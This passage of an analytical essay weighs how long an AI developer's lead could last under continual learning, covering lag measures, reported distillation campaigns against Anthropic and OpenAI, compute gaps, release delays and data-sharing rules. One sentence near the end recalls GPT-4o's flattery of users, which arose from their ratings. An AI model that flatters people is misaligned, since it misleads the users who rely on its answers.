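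A lag measured in months can also fail to show that the gap in ability is growing. The blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 reached a level that American models had passed 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. In the same post, scaling01 estimates that the leading Chinese developers would need eight or nine months from the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April to match it.

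A lead can be measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, or by how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The second figure is larger when the leader is improving faster. Suppose the leader gains 20 points a year, the follower gains 10, and the gap is 8 points. The follower is where the leader was 4.8 months ago, but it will take 9.6 months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader will be 16 points ahead. If continual learning made the leader improve faster than its rivals, the first measure, which is the usual one, would understate its lead.

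### What rivals gain from distillation

American developers have repeatedly accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the messages to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

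The accusations continued through the year. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* reports that Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba for another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba denied wrongdoing, and nobody has independently verified the claim. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, that tried to extract the private reasoning behind its models' answers. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI named Moonshot. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse and have an interest in restricting them. Anthropic, for instance, used its report to argue for export controls on chips.

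A rival may learn little even from a large number of exchanges. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert calculates that MiniMax and Moonshot might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion for supervised fine-tuning. Lambert thinks the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he doesn't consider it crucial to the Chinese companies' success. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect.

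Distillation works best when the student model is not too small. Epoch AI cites versions of Alibaba's Qwen models trained on about 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's answers. The one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 for R1, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer achieve similar results across a broad range of abilities with several times less computing power. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill.

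After Kimi K3 appeared, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation was becoming less important. Developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 much. Lambert thinks distillation still helps a model get started in a field where its developer has little experience. A leader whose model learned from use would often be ahead in such fields, so distillation could still help rivals catch up there.

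How much of the leader's experience a rival could gain by questioning the public model depends on what it asks. General habits, such as checking a contract's definitions before its clauses, would appear in thousands of answers, but rare lessons would not. A fault that comes up once in ten million sessions would appear about three times in 28.8 million exchanges if they resembled ordinary use. But Anthropic describes huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few skills, such as programming and tool use. A rival that didn't know about the fault would have no reason to ask about it. Questioning the public model also wouldn't reveal anything stored in one customer's private adapter.

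The sessions themselves would be more revealing. OpenAI says that the operators it caught did not gain direct access to stored user conversations. But *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying conversations from third parties as harder to stop than direct attacks. A buyer would get real users' requests and corrections along with the model's answers, which is much closer to buying the experience the model learns from. However, the conversations that people or resellers are willing to sell probably exclude most confidential business work.

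Continual learning could also make copying faster. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A rival that collects new answers currently has to wait for its next training run to learn from them, but a rival whose model learned continually could do so within days.

### Why the record may mislead

Almost none of the models in these comparisons learned from use after release. Their developers competed on methods, computing power and prepared data, much of which rivals could buy or reproduce. The four-month lag is therefore good evidence of how quickly a method spreads, but very weak evidence of how long a rival would take to match what a model learned from a year of work in hospitals or law firms.

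The record also covers mainly released models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures to Epoch AI's index and estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 (range 158 to 166). The best public model in late February scored about 156, and no public model reached 161 until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Anthropic may therefore have had a sizeable lead for two months that outsiders couldn't measure. But the February version may not have been as good as the one Anthropic later tested, and OpenAI presumably had unreleased models too.

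Developers have delayed releases before. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 came out 218 days after it finished training, whereas Fable 5 came out about 114 days after Mythos finished training, if that was in mid-February. The time between public releases would measure the real lead fairly well if every developer waited equally long, but it understates the lead when the leader waits longer than its rivals. American developers may wait longer if they test more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which scaling01 thinks could add a month to the true gap.

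### What could lengthen or shorten a lead

Computing power is the advantage rivals would find hardest to copy. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. If distillation cut a follower's computing needs to a third, a tenfold disadvantage would still be more than threefold. Epoch AI also notes that a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. Learning from use would require more computing power, because the developer has to process each day's sessions as well as serve them.

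A leader could also block distillation by withholding its best model, but it would then learn from fewer people. The technology blog Interconnected predicts that restricted releases would only temporarily set back Chinese companies that rely on distillation, mostly the smaller independent ones. Larger companies have exclusive data, such as ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices.

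Secrecy protects a complicated method better than a simple one. A developer might need years of trial and error to merge lessons from thousands of workplaces, and rivals couldn't see most of that process from outside. If something close to self-distillation turns out to be enough, any competent laboratory could reproduce it from published papers. Exclusive access to difficult work would then matter more than the method, favouring developers that had already persuaded hospitals, banks and engineering firms to let models learn from their work.

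Rivals can also learn from the leader's public mistakes. When OpenAI explained how users' ratings had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, other developers learned about the danger without having to withdraw a model themselves. The first developer to achieve continual learning would probably make several such mistakes in public, and might have to discard weeks of learning to undo one, while followers designed their systems to avoid it.

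Regulators could force a leader to share its data, as they have begun to do in web search. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised data on searches and clicks on fair terms, and in September 2025 an American court ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Such an order might not change the market much, since giving Bing all of Google's data left Google's share unchanged in the simulation by Allcott and colleagues. It could matter more in AI if rare cases are as valuable as they seem, but those cases would also be the hardest to share. A search for cheap flights is fairly easy to anonymise, but a session about a company's merger could identify the company even with its name removed.
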